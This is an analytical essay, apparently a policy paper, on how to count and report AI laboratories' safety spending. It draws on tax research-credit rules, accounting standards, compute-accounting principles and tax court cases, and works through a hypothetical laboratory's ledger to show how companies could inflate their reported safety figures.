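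Companies have good reason to stress the risk of a run, because so much money depends on whether it is risky. The tax adviser Ryan's *Applying for SR&ED During Experimental Production* (2023) calls identifying risk the key to claiming all of the production costs. BDO Canada, another adviser, says that potential problems are enough, even if the run goes smoothly. An AI laboratory could follow the same advice by adding an untried safety method to its flagship run and arguing that the method might have ruined the model.

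The Canadian agency has some protection against this. It looks for evidence such as special operating instructions, senior managers' approval, a dedicated production line and smaller quantities than usual, though no single item is decisive. It also excludes any production beyond what the experiment needs. A reduced-scale trial would fit that evidence well, unlike a full-size run of the same method that the laboratory always intended to sell.

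### When extra cost and shrinking back give different answers

The laboratory's extra costs are 20 million dollars for projects A, C and D together, 12 million for the refusal training in B, and 8 million for the comparison in E. They total 40 million, or 8.5 percent, the same as under the 80 percent rule with shrinking back. The results match because, in this ledger, the laboratory could drop any piece of work that serves only safety without changing the rest.

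The two rules can differ in other cases:

- Suppose a 10 million dollar project spends 8.5 million on safety and 1.5 million on product work that would have happened anyway. It passes the 80 percent test, so all 10 million counts, but its extra cost is only 8.5 million.
- Suppose people take longer to compare answers because they have to consider possible harms, and this raises the cost of a training project from 50 to 55 million dollars. The project has no separate safety part to shrink back to, but its extra cost is 5 million.
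- Suppose the laboratory sets a fixed budget of 20 million dollars for a training run and replaces a tenth of the examples with safety examples. Shrinking back would find 2 million dollars of safety work. The extra cost is zero, because the laboratory would have spent the 20 million regardless.

The last case matters for AI because developers often decide how much computing to use before they decide exactly what to use it for. A safety team may then use a large share of a run's computing, leaving less for other uses, without raising the total cost.

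An extra-cost rule also has to specify what the laboratory would have done otherwise. If the comparison is with the same work minus its safety parts, the extra cost is 40 million dollars. But a company that cared only about profit would still train its model to refuse some requests, because customers and the press would punish it otherwise. It might also develop a misuse classifier for the same reason, and test for dangerous capabilities if the law required it. If the laboratory had to exclude everything such a company would have done, only the 10 million for project A and the 8 million for the safety comparison might remain, which is 3.8 percent. The tax rules avoid this problem by comparing the company's spending only with what it would have spent without the research. A safety rule should likewise compare the project with and without its safety work, whatever the company's reasons for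 that work.

### Allowing a fixed share of the rest

American tax law contains a compromise for work that nobody can separate, as part of its stricter rules for software that a company uses in its own administration. Many systems also allow customers to place orders or look up records, and the regulation in the eCFR calls these "dual function software". It treats them as follows:

1. The tax authority presumes that the software is mainly for internal use, so the company gets no credit unless the software passes an extra test of innovation and economic risk.
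2. The company may pick out any part that serves only outsiders and count its research costs in full.
3. If a mixed part remains, the company may count 25 percent of its research costs, provided it reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10 percent of its use.

In the regulation's examples, a company spends $50,000 on research for a system of this kind. If it can show that half the spending went on a part that only outsiders use, it counts $25,000. If it cannot separate out such a part but expects 15 percent outside use, it counts $12,500. If it expects only 5 percent, it counts nothing unless the software passes the innovation test. If it can separate out half the spending and expects 15 percent outside use of the remainder, it counts $25,000 plus a quarter of the other $25,000, for a total of $31,250.

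The Treasury explained in the Federal Register (2016) why it chose this rule over others. One commenter wanted a primary-purpose test, since the statute refers to software developed "primarily" for internal use. The Treasury replied that a list of specific functions would be clearer and more consistent. Others proposed an 80 percent test, but the Treasury noted that Congress had not included one in this exclusion. Another commenter thought a company expecting 60 percent outside use should be able to count 60 percent of the cost. The Treasury rejected that too, and described the 25 percent allowance as a benefit that companies could choose not to use.

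Companies also complained that they could not always split a system into single-function parts, and that they did not know at the start of a project how people would use the result. The Treasury still required companies to estimate use at the start, because it wanted the credit to encourage research and not to become an "unanticipated reward" for work already under way. But it allowed any objective and reasonable way of measuring use, including processing time, the amount of data transferred or the number of screens.

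To apply this rule to project B, the laboratory first subtracts the 12 million dollars for refusals and the 20 million for instructions. It then counts a quarter of the remaining 28 million, or 7 million, as safety spending. Adding this to the 12 million for refusals brings project B's safety spending to 19 million. With 20 million for projects A, C and D and 8 million for the safety comparison, the total is 47 million, or 10 percent.

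The laboratory also needs something to measure in place of outside use. It could record why people preferred one answer to another when they compared pairs. If avoiding harm decided 15 percent of those choices, the shared work would pass the 10 percent threshold. If it decided 5 percent, the 7 million would come off the laboratory's total, which would return to 40 million.

A fixed share does not reflect how much of the work serves safety. The laboratory would count 7 million dollars whether harm decided 10 percent of the comparisons or 90 percent. A proportional rule would count 2.8 million in the first case and 25.2 million in the second, so the fixed share overcounts projects with little safety content and undercounts those with a lot. But a proportional rule would give the laboratory and the checker a reason to dispute every percentage point, while under the fixed share they only have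 to agree on whether the work reaches 10 percent.

### Information, gaming and incentives

| Rule | Safety total (million dollars) | Share | What a checker must find out | How a developer could raise the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | 20 | 4.3% | Why the laboratory ran each project | Write project plans that put safety first |
| Extra cost | 40 | 8.5% | What the work would have cost without its safety parts | Understate the ordinary cost |
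| Fixed share | 47 | 10% | Which costs serve only safety, and whether the rest passes the threshold | Describe ordinary work as shared |

Main-purpose rules need the fewest figures but rely most heavily on how the laboratory describes its own work. They would also discourage the safety comparison in project E. The laboratory could count the 8 million dollars if it ran the same comparison as a separate project on a smaller model, but it could count none of it if the comparison were part of the flagship run. Researchers may learn more from the flagship model, because customers will use it.

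The fixed share is the easiest to exploit on a large scale. The laboratory could argue that the remaining 382 million dollars of the flagship run is also shared work, because the run makes the model both safer and more capable. If a checker accepted that at least 10 percent of the run served safety, the laboratory could add a quarter of it, or 95.5 million dollars. Its safety total would rise to 142.5 million dollars and its share to 30 percent, with no change in its work. A safety rule with a fixed share would need to exclude training runs whose main purpose is to produce a model for sale, or set a low limit on how much shared work a developer can count.

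The American text also has a smaller gap. It explains how to take out the part that serves only outsiders, but not the part that serves only the company. If the laboratory left its 20 million dollars of instruction training in the shared pool, the pool would be 48 million, and a quarter of that would be 12 million. The laboratory's total would rise from 47 to 52 million, an increase of 11 percent, provided the larger pool still passed the 10 percent threshold.

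The fixed share encourages careful accounting of safety spending. Each million dollars that the laboratory can show it spent only on safety counts in full, while a million left in the pool counts as only 250,000 dollars.

The extra-cost rule is harder to exploit where the ordinary cost is well known. Union Carbide had made polyethylene many times with its usual catalyst, and the Canadian agency expects a factory's standard costs to be available and verifiable. A laboratory trains each flagship model once, so it has no such record. It could claim that, without the safety purpose, it would have spent only 20 million dollars on project B, all for instruction training. That would make B's extra cost 40 million and raise the total to 68 million, or 14 percent.

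That claim is not obviously dishonest. If the laboratory treats the useful model as its starting point, the extra cost of safety is 12 million dollars. If it treats the safe model as its starting point, the extra cost of usefulness is 20 million, and the other 40 million counts as safety spending. The shared 28 million is assigned to whichever aim comes first in the calculation. The courts could avoid this question in Union Carbide's case because the company plainly ran its plants to make chemicals. In project B, neither aim is plainly the starting point, so a rule would have to specify one. Starting from capability would at least keep the shared cost out of a developer's safety claim.

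### Safety built into the training method

Suppose the laboratory replaces project B with a single new method. It writes a set of principles covering both helpfulness and harm, and trains the model against all of them at once. The work still costs 60 million dollars, but it no longer includes a separately budgeted set of refusal examples. The laboratory has never trained this model without the principles, so it has no ordinary cost to subtract.

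Canada's agency has a procedure for production runs without a standard cost. The company may choose a comparable cost, supported by evidence, if it gives a reasonable estimate of the research spending. The laboratory might use its previous model, but if preference training cost 40 million dollars for that model and 60 million for the new one, most of the difference probably comes from the new model's size. It would be better to compare two small models, one trained with the full set of principles and one with only those about helpfulness. If the full set took 20 percent more computing and staff time, the laboratory could estimate the ordinary cost of training the new model at 50 million and claim the other 10 million, though the ratio might not hold at full size.

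But if the small models cost the same to train, the laboratory would have no extra cost to claim for project B. Its safety total would fall from 40 to 28 million dollars, or from 8.5 to 6 percent, even if the new method made the model safer. A laboratory that kept its separate refusal training, or bought an expensive filter to add at the end, would report the higher figure. A new method that was cheaper than ordinary training would also add nothing to the total.

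Canadian manufacturers made a similar complaint when their tax authority moved towards counting only extra costs. Wong (2004) made the same charge in *SR&ED change penalizes shopfloor innovation*. According to Pulp and Paper Canada, industries that experimented on their production lines were losing 90 percent or more of their credits. A company that spent a million dollars on test runs could previously have received 200,000 dollars, and a cut of that size would leave it with 20,000 or less.

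The extra-cost rule is reasonable for a subsidy, and the manufacturers' figures do not show that it put them at a disadvantage compared with other companies. If the credit fell by 90 percent, about 900,000 dollars of the million would have paid for ordinary production, which the company could usually sell. The remaining 100,000 still earned credit at 20 percent, as it would have if spent in a separate laboratory. A company that found a cheaper way to do the same research also needed less help paying for it.

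The objection is stronger against a published measure of safety effort. Readers will probably take a higher percentage as a sign of a more careful developer, and under an extra-cost rule a developer can raise its percentage by choosing expensive additions over cheap changes to its main method. The effect in the ledger is only 2.5 percentage points, which seems too small to make a developer choose a worse method for publicity. A legal minimum would tempt developers more. If a regulator required them to spend 25 percent on safety, as the AI Futures Project suggests for compute, a laboratory that switched to the integrated method would have to fund another 12 million dollars of safety work to replace what it could no longer count.

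A fixed share would reduce the effect. If all of the new method qualified as shared work, the laboratory could count 15 million of the method's 60 million dollars and report a total of 43 million, or 9.1 percent, down from 10 percent before the change. Under a main-purpose rule, the switch could help or hurt the laboratory. It would report 80 million if it convinced a checker that safety was the method's main aim and 20 million if it did not.

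The small-model comparison is also a partial answer under the extra-cost rule. The laboratory would run it only to learn what the safety principles do and what they cost, so the comparison would count as safety research if the answer was not already known. If it cost 3 million dollars, the laboratory would recover a quarter of the 12 million it had lost, and outsiders would have some evidence of whether the integrated method worked.

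## Counting staff time and computing, and choosing the denominator

The example ledger gives each project a single cost, but a real laboratory would have to work that cost out from salaries, chips and cloud bills that several projects share. Statisticians, tax authorities and accountants have different rules about whose pay counts and whether a company's own chips count. Suppose the laboratory's 470 million dollars of research consists of 70 million for staff and 400 million for computing, and its 40 million of separable safety research consists of 15 million for staff and 25 million for computing. The laboratory could then truthfully report that safety takes 21 percent of its staff budget, 6 percent of its computing budget or 8.5 percent of the two together.

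### Counting one engineer

Statisticians who follow the Frascati Manual count research staff in full-time equivalents. They divide the hours a person spent on research during the year by the hours a full-time employee conventionally works, and nobody can count as more than one. Suppose an engineer works the conventional total of 1,800 hours a year. She spends 720 hours training a model to refuse harmful requests, 720 training it to follow instructions, and 360 running the misuse classifier. If both kinds of training are research, she counts as 0.8 of a researcher. A safety version of the measure would count her as 0.4 of a safety researcher, and could list the classifier work separately as 0.2 of a person in safety operations. A headcount by primary team would count her as one or zero safety staff, depending on her team.

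The American research tax credit counts wages only for people who do the research, directly supervise it or directly support it. Direct supervision means first-line management, so a head of safety who manages only other managers does not qualify for that work, even if she is a scientist. Direct support includes the work of a machinist who makes a part for an experimental model, but not that of a payroll clerk. At an AI laboratory, an engineer who repairs failed experiments would probably qualify, but a recruiter would not.

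The engineer who splits her time spends 80 percent of it on research. If she earns 400,000 dollars, her whole salary counts toward the credit, including the 80,000 dollars for running the classifier, because the tax code treats 80 percent as substantially all of her time. At 79 percent, only 316,000 dollars would count. A safety rule with the same allowance would count 160,000 dollars, because she spends only 40 percent of her time on safety research.

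Wages can also rise without any extra work. The American credit uses taxable pay, which includes shares when they become taxable. Private companies often grant shares that employees are taxed on only after the company goes public, so a stock market listing can put several years of share pay into one year's research wages. If a laboratory's safety staff had worked there longer and held more shares than its other researchers, safety's portion of research wages would jump in the year of the listing, even though full-time equivalents would not change.

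Neither method counts work that AI systems do. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Their work appears in the company's costs only as computing. If a laboratory handed its safety experiments to agents, it would report fewer safety researchers and more safety computing. A staff count would then show a decline even if the laboratory was running more experiments.

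### Owned chips, rented chips and the primary-user rule

| Rule | Chips the company owns | Computing the company rents |
|---|---|---|
| Frascati statistics | Research share of the purchase price, in the year of purchase | Research share of the rent |
| US research credit | Excluded | Counts if the company is not the computer's primary user and meets other conditions |
| UK research relief | Excluded, though a separate allowance covers research equipment | Cloud services used directly in research |
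| US company accounts | Depreciation, for as long as research uses the chips | Research share of the rent |

The American credit excludes equipment that a company depreciates, meaning equipment whose cost it spreads over several years, such as AI chips. It does cover payments to use someone else's computers in qualified research. Under Treasury regulations, another party must own and operate the computer, it must be off the claimant's premises, and the claimant must not be its primary user.

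Under these conditions, the same safety experiments can be treated differently depending on how the laboratory gets its computing. If it rents time on cloud machines shared with many other customers, all 25 million dollars of its safety computing could count. If it reserves a block of chips for a year, it may be their primary user, in which case none of the money would count. If it buys the chips, none of it counts.

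In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernise the rule. Andrew Leahey, who teaches tax law at Drexel University, supported the request in *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026). He accepted the rule's purpose of stopping a company from claiming the credit by renting its own computer back to itself. But he thought the test made sense only when a computer was one identifiable machine. In a modern data centre, the computer might be a chip, a rack, a virtual machine or a whole cloud region. A developer could be the only user of a rack and still use only 2 percent of the building. Leahey added that companies have ordinary commercial reasons to reserve capacity, such as security and performance. A laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities has a particularly good reason not to share its machines.

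Leahey proposed a presumption that a customer is buying a service if the provider owns, operates and maintains the equipment, keeps it off the customer's premises and bears the risks of ownership. The tax authority could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the customer would bear the loss if the hardware fell in value.

There are also reasons to keep the rule. Officials can often check who uses a machine from its logs, but they have to read each contract to find out who bears the risks of ownership. A long reservation can also be close to a purchase. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic has agreed to pay Broadcom about 161.2 billion dollars in rent for Google-designed chips under five-year leases that it cannot leave unless there is a default. It has also agreed to buy up to 120.5 billion dollars of computing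 from SpaceXAI, but it can cancel that deal on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. If newer chips then made the old ones nearly worthless, Anthropic would still owe the Broadcom rent but could cancel the SpaceXAI deal. Under Leahey's test, the SpaceXAI deal looks like a service and the Broadcom leases are a doubtful case.

A relaxed rule would also give developers a reason to lease chips instead of buying them, since owned chips would still not count. And most of the money would pay for computing that developers were going to use anyway. Union Carbide's claim for its raw materials failed for the same reason.

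The United Kingdom has included cloud computing and data licences in its research relief for accounting periods beginning on or after 1 April 2023. Cloud computing covers remote storage, hardware, operating systems and software platforms, to the extent the company uses them directly in research. The British rules have no primary-user test, so a British laboratory could include a reserved block of chips that an American one might have to leave out.

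A measure of safety work need not distinguish between owned and rented chips. The laboratory could charge every project the same rate for an hour on the same kind of chip, whoever owns it. The rate would have to reflect the chip's power, because counting hours alone can mislead. If safety researchers get 20 of every 100 chip-hours, but their old chips do a quarter as much work per hour as the chips everyone else uses, they get only about 6 percent of the laboratory's computing.

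### Closing loopholes in the cost of a model

Some AI laws raise a related accounting problem because they apply only to models or developers above a certain size. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers near such a threshold have a reason to report a low figure. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles to prevent this.

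Casper and colleagues' first principle is to count everything a developer spends on the way to the finished system, including preparing data and training any teacher model. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of a more powerful one, the teacher, which can be far cheaper than training it from scratch. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of 6 million dollars. They say it learned partly from the more powerful DeepSeek-R1, whose training is not included in that budget. Guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would permit this omission, while draft guidelines from the European Commission would count the teacher's training.

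A developer that publishes the share of its research spending that goes to safety can use the same loophole to shrink the total. Suppose 300 million dollars of the cost of the laboratory's flagship run went to a teacher model, and the laboratory excluded that amount by calling the model a separate project. Its reported research spending would fall from 470 million to 170 million dollars, and its 40 million dollars of safety research would rise from 8.5 to 24 percent of the total.

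Casper and colleagues would exclude the cost of free, openly available resources, since every developer starts with those. They suggest an exception for resources that the developer itself released within about the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-trained model and then build on it without counting the cost of that earlier training.

Casper and colleagues would also let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, provided it doesn't make the model more capable. Their examples are removing child abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. This exemption would keep safety work from pushing a developer over a threshold, but it would also give developers a reason to label other work as safety. Suppose a law applied to developers that spent more than 400 million dollars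 a quarter on development. If the laboratory excluded its 40 million of safety research and 30 million of safety operations, its total would be 430 million and the law would still apply. If it described all of project B as safety work, its total would fall to 390 million and the law would no longer apply. Casper and colleagues recognise this risk and would require an auditable justification for each exemption.

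They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and computing, because a developer can swap one for the other. Generating data with a model, for example, costs less than paying people to write it but uses far more computing. Similarly, if the laboratory replaced the people who compare answers in project B with a model, its safety computing would rise while its safety spending might fall. A reader who saw only one of the figures could easily misread the change.

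They leave human labour out of development costs. This makes sense for judging how powerful a model might be, but it would not suit a measure of safety work. In the ledger, it would drop 15 of the 40 million dollars of safety research, and a project in which researchers spent months studying a small model would count for almost nothing.

### What company accounts show

American and international accounting standards define research as a planned search for new knowledge, and development as using that knowledge to design something new or substantially improved. American companies count pay, materials, outside services and a reasonable share of indirect costs as research and development, but not routine quality control or trouble-shooting during commercial production. Both sets of standards require a company to disclose its total research and development expense for the year, but not to divide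 it by purpose. For financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, new American rules will require listed companies to split expenses such as research into categories that include pay and depreciation but not safety.

Anthropic's accounts are an example of what outsiders can learn from such rules. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, before a planned stock market listing. It reported computing and infrastructure costs of 8.95 billion dollars for the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

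| First half of 2026 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | 5.93 |

The first two figures come from the accounts, and Tom's Hardware estimated the others. The 5.93 billion includes any safety research, along with the training of new models and the company's own use of Claude.

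Anthropic does not disclose how it divides the cost of its single pool of computing between training, research and serving customers. Gan quotes the same filing as saying that the company plans and assesses computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". So even the split between research costs and customer costs depends on a method that investors cannot see. For example, if Anthropic counted the chips it keeps spare for busy hours as a cost of serving customers, research would look cheaper.

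Accounts record what computing cost, which may be much less than what the company gave up by using it. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it has. In the first half of 2026, it earned nearly 7 dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. If additional computing earned revenue at the same rate, a safety experiment that used 1 million dollars of computing would mean turning away nearly 7 million dollars of sales.

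The filing does not appear to have a line item for safety. A draft that Reuters saw in September did not disclose Anthropic's spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Gan reports such a figure from the October version, and Gan takes his estimate of Anthropic's safety share from a blog post.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July. Business Today reported that Anthropic called the estimate conservative and said that computing is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people. Gan points out that the estimate relies on "best-effort labels" for a single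 week. Other leading developers have published less, but one week is a short sample. A large training run could lower the share, and a round of safety tests before a release could raise it.

The post also gave a figure of 12 percent, which journalists interpreted differently. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* took it as the share of computing for AI-driven research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took it as the share of research computing used for AI-driven research, which is not a measure of safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing went to safety monitoring. The readings differ in both what they count and what they divide it by.

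If the 6 percent had held throughout the first half of the year and applied to all 5.93 billion dollars of training, research and internal use, Anthropic would have spent about 360 million dollars on computing for safety. That would be 4 percent of its total computing costs and 2.2 percent of its revenue. This is only a rough illustration, because the week fell outside that period and Anthropic may define research computing more narrowly than Tom's Hardware does.

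### Research, computing or all costs

The laboratory's 40 million dollars of safety research is 8.5 percent of its research spending. If it also spends 500 million a quarter on serving customers, and all its costs come to 1 billion dollars, the same 40 million is 4 percent of its total costs.

If the number of customers doubles and the cost of serving them rises to 1 billion dollars, the share falls to 2.7 percent, even though the laboratory has not cut safety work or sped up capability research. Total costs are therefore a poor denominator for judging whether safety research is keeping pace with capability research, and research spending is a better one. Total costs are more useful for judging how much of the company's resources go to safety, especially if safety spending includes the cost of running classifiers, which grows with the number of customers.

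The numerator and denominator must cover the same kinds of spending. The laboratory spends 30 million dollars on safety operations, which are not research. Adding this to its spending on safety research gives 70 million dollars. If the laboratory divided that total by its research spending alone, it would report 15 percent. Dividing it by all its costs gives 7 percent.

Research spending is easier to manipulate as a denominator than total costs. A laboratory can argue that its staff's everyday use of its own model is an office cost, or that free public access is a customer cost even when the laboratory trains on the conversations. Moving 70 million dollars of these costs out of research would raise the safety share from 8.5 to 10 percent. Total costs don't change when a company reclassifies an item, and an auditor already checks them.

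Comparisons between companies or between years are even harder. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its computing spending into research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. If a developer with the same split spent 5 percent of its total computing budget on safety in both years, it could report that safety's share of research computing had risen from 6.7 to 10 percent.

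A developer could avoid most of these problems by publishing the safety amount in dollars beside its research spending, total computing and total costs. Readers could then choose the ratio that suited their question and notice a change in one denominator by comparing it with the others.

### Base amounts and the value of a low starting year

Tax authorities often want to reward research that a company would not otherwise have done, so they subtract a base amount that reflects its past spending. The base can encourage companies to move or relabel spending. The proposed American safety credit has a similar weakness because it would require a developer to spend more than it did the year before.

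When Congress introduced the research credit in 1981, it set the rate at 25 percent of spending above the average of the previous three years. Under a safety credit of this kind, a laboratory that spent 40 million dollars on safety research every year would receive nothing. If it alternated between 20 and 60 million, it would spend the same on average but receive 6.7 million dollars in each high year, when the base would be about 33 million. A company that permanently raised its spending would also raise its base for the next three years and lose much of the benefit.

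Congress changed the formula in 1989. The new base depended on the share of sales a company had spent on research between 1984 and 1988, with special rules for younger companies. Doing more research no longer raised a company's base, but a firm with unusually low research spending in the 1980s gained an advantage that could last for decades.

Many companies now use a simpler formula, which gives them a credit of 14 percent of the amount by which their research spending exceeds half of its average over the previous three years. The steady laboratory would receive 2.8 million dollars a year, or 5.6 million over two years, and the alternating one would receive about 6.1 million over the same two years. Halving the base therefore removes most of the reward for alternating, but the credit also pays for a good deal of research that is not new.

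Low reported spending in earlier years still increases the credit. If the laboratory had reported only 10 million dollars of safety research in each of the three earlier years because it used a narrow definition, its credit this year would rise from 2.8 to 4.9 million. To prevent this, American law requires companies to calculate earlier years' spending on the same basis as the current year's. The same issue would arise if the Treasury relaxed the primary-user rule. Suppose a developer spent 10 billion dollars on newly eligible computing this year, after an average of 4 billion a year over the previous three. Its credit on that computing would be 1.12 billion dollars if the base included the earlier computing, and 1.4 billion if it didn't.

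Growth in safety spending is weak evidence for a published safety claim, even when a developer calculates it the same way every year, because the whole industry is growing so fast. Anthropic's computing costs rose from 2.33 billion dollars in the first half of 2025 to 8.95 billion a year later. A developer with the same costs that always spent 5 percent of them on safety could announce that its safety spending had nearly quadrupled, from about 117 to 448 million dollars. If its revenue also matched Anthropic's, which rose from 1.16 to 16.29 billion dollars, its safety spending would have fallen from 10 percent of revenue to less than 3 percent.

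## Records, registration and advance notice

The example laboratory can report that 8.5 percent of its research spending goes to safety only if it can show which costs belong to which work. Suppose its accounts contained only the five project totals. The laboratory could not then separate refusal training from instruction training in project B, new tests from routine ones in C, development from operation in D, or the safety comparison from the rest of the flagship run in E. American tax courts place the burden of proof on the claimant, and a checker who did the same would reject all four projects. Project A would still count because it is a single study whose costs don't need to be divided. The laboratory also could not subtract its safety operations from the total, so its safety share would be 10 million of 500 million dollars, or 2 percent. The other 30 million dollars of safety research,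 in projects B to E, would not be counted.

### What companies file, and when

American companies claim the research credit on Form 6765, where most used to give little more than totals for wages, supplies, rented computers and outside contractors. The IRS has added Section G, in which companies break these costs down by business component. In October 2025, the IRS (2025) announced that Section G would stay optional for 2025, after companies asked for more time to comment. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) make Section G compulsory for tax years beginning after 2025, and Hehle (2026), in *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study*, confirmed in November 2026 that this date still stood. Some small claimants are exempt, including companies with at most $1.5 million of eligible research spending and $50 million of average yearly receipts, if they claim on their original return.

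A company completes Section G as follows:

1. It adds up the eligible spending on each component and ranks the components by size.
2. It lists them from the largest down until the list covers at least 80 percent of its eligible spending, or until it has listed 50.
3. It gives each one a name or code that matches its own books, and classes it as a product, a process or something else.
4. It splits the wages for each component among people who did the research, directly supervised it or directly supported it, and adds the other costs. It can usually count only 65 percent of what it pays contractors.
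5. It enters everything else as a single combined item.

The 80 percent rule would work badly if a safety regulator copied it unchanged. The flagship run accounts for $390 million of the laboratory's $470 million in research spending, or 83 percent, so the laboratory could list that run alone and put all its other projects in the combined item. The rule would work better if it applied only to the $40 million claimed as safety work. Refusal training ($12 million), the interpretability study ($10 million), the safety comparison ($8 million) and either of the two $5 million projects add up to $35 million, so the laboratory would have to list four projects.

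The IRS requires more detail from a company that asks for a refund after filing its original return. The company must identify every component and the research activities for each, and give its total spending on wages, supplies and contractors. Under a temporary arrangement that runs to 10 January 2027, it has 45 days to correct an incomplete claim. Until June 2024, it also had to name the people who did each activity and state what each was trying to discover, according to an IRS memo on the change. For a safety claim, what the researchers were trying to discover would be among the most useful items, because it is evidence of purpose.

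Other countries ask for more explanation and less arithmetic.

| Country | What a company files | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Form 6765, with costs for each main component | With the tax return |
| United Kingdom | A notice that it intends to claim, if it is new to the relief or has not claimed for three years | Six months after the accounting period ends |
| United Kingdom | An additional information form describing its main projects and their costs | No later than the claim |
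| Canada | Form T661, with a description of each project | 18 months after the tax year ends |
| Australia | A registration of its core and supporting activities with the industry department | 10 months after the income year ends, and before the tax claim |

On the Canadian form, a company has 350 words to describe the uncertainties it tried to overcome, 700 for the work it did that year and 350 for the advance it achieved or attempted. The British form requires similar information, along with the names of the senior person responsible for the claim and any outside agent who helped with it. In Australia, officials can still examine a company's activities after registration and refuse them, so registration does not mean that they agree with the company.

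All of these deadlines fall after the end of the year in which the work took place. Even in Britain, companies give HMRC advance notice only of the claim, not of the work. A company can therefore wait to see how its projects turned out before deciding how to describe them. Australian companies may ask for a ruling on activities they have not yet carried out, but they do not have to. A safety register that required entries before the results were known would be stricter than any of the four tax systems.

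### What courts accepted as proof

Nevco, a scoreboard maker, claimed the research tax credit on the salary and bonus of its president and chief operating officer, Gary Robert, for 2014 and 2015. The claimants contended that he had spent about 50 to 65 percent of his time developing new products, according to Grant Thornton's *Tax Court sides with IRS R&D credit claim*. The Tax Court denied the credit in Moore v. Commissioner (2023), named after the company's owner and her husband. The IRS had sought an additional $68,263 in tax from the couple for 2014 and $141,945 for 2015, according to Freeman Law's *Tax Court in Brief*.

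In the appeal, *Scott Moore v. CIR* (2024), Judge Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit explained why the evidence was insufficient. Nevco's payroll records showed how long employees worked but not what they worked on, and Robert had kept no written account of his time. The IRS accepted that he had done a lot of research, and it had already accepted the director of engineering's salary. But the credit covers only research that meets the legal tests, and Robert could not estimate, even roughly, how much of his did. Easterbrook called the missing records "a big problem" but based his decision on the missing estimate.

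An AI laboratory could easily make the same mistake. A research director might truthfully say that she spends 60 percent of her time on alignment. If her laboratory counts both refusal training and instruction training as alignment, that figure is not an estimate of her time on safety work.

Phoenix Design Group, a Tennessee engineering firm, had the kind of records that Nevco lacked. The firm designs heating, electrical and plumbing systems for hospitals and laboratories. It claimed credits for more than 200 projects between 2013 and 2016, and it agreed with the IRS to litigate three of them as a sample. Its employees had logged 16,650 hours on a hospital in Mississippi, divided among mechanical, electrical and plumbing work, and 12,671 hours on a science building at Vanderbilt University. In *Phoenix Design Group, Inc. v. Commissioner* (2024), the U.S. Tax Court found that none of the three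 projects qualified. The firm also had to pay penalties, which it had agreed with the IRS to do if it lost.

The timesheets showed how long people had worked and on which system, but not what they were trying to find out. For the plumbing work, the firm produced drawings that seemed to show revisions but did not explain them. Greaves wrote that he was "unable to derive meaning from the design drawings" for part of the Vanderbilt project. The firm also failed to distinguish its senior engineers' work from its junior engineers' work. Maroney, of the tax consultancy KBKG, stresses that the firm never showed that experimentation made up substantially all of its activities, and that complying with building codes is not enough. Even good records can cause trouble if they divide the work too finely. The firm had booked its time on the Vanderbilt building under at least 18 project numbers, but the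 trial covered only one of them, and Greaves disregarded evidence about the rest.

The firm had also tried to limit the IRS's demands for documents to the sample projects. The court refused, as it did in a similar case, Kapur, according to The Tax Adviser's *Tax Court declines to limit discovery for sampled research credit claims*. A laboratory could not safely keep thorough records for a few projects and neglect the others.

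In *Suder v. Comm'r* (2014), the U.S. Tax Court considered research credits that Estech Systems, a Texas company that designed telephone systems, had claimed for 76 projects between 2004 and 2007. The two sides chose 12 projects as representative, and Judge Vasquez accepted 11 of them, including a reporting tool that the company had abandoned before building it. He rejected Chameleon, which let users change the colours and button shapes on their screens.

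Estech had no precise record of how employees divided their time. Harvey Wende, the senior vice president who led product development, had estimated a percentage for each of them. The IRS objected that he had no training in tax or accounting. Vasquez thought it mattered more that Wende knew the staff and their work intimately. Wende went through the list in court person by person, and much of the testimony from the eight former employees the IRS called as witnesses supported him.

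The estimates in Suder, which lawyers cite as the case in which testimony and estimates were enough, covered only the division of time. The court also had more than 170,000 pages of exhibits. Estech followed a written development process in which senior managers approved specifications before engineers started work, and it kept a searchable database of every fault its testers found. Vasquez could see what the engineers had tried and how they had revised it, so he needed Wende only to estimate how they had divided their time.

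Vasquez was less generous about the pay of the founder, Eric Suder, which made up about two thirds of all the wages claimed. Suder was semi-retired and worked 20 to 30 hours a week. He had received $8.7 million for 2004, and Vasquez ruled that only $2.4 million was reasonable. A highly paid founder who joined a safety team could inflate a safety total based on salaries in the same way.

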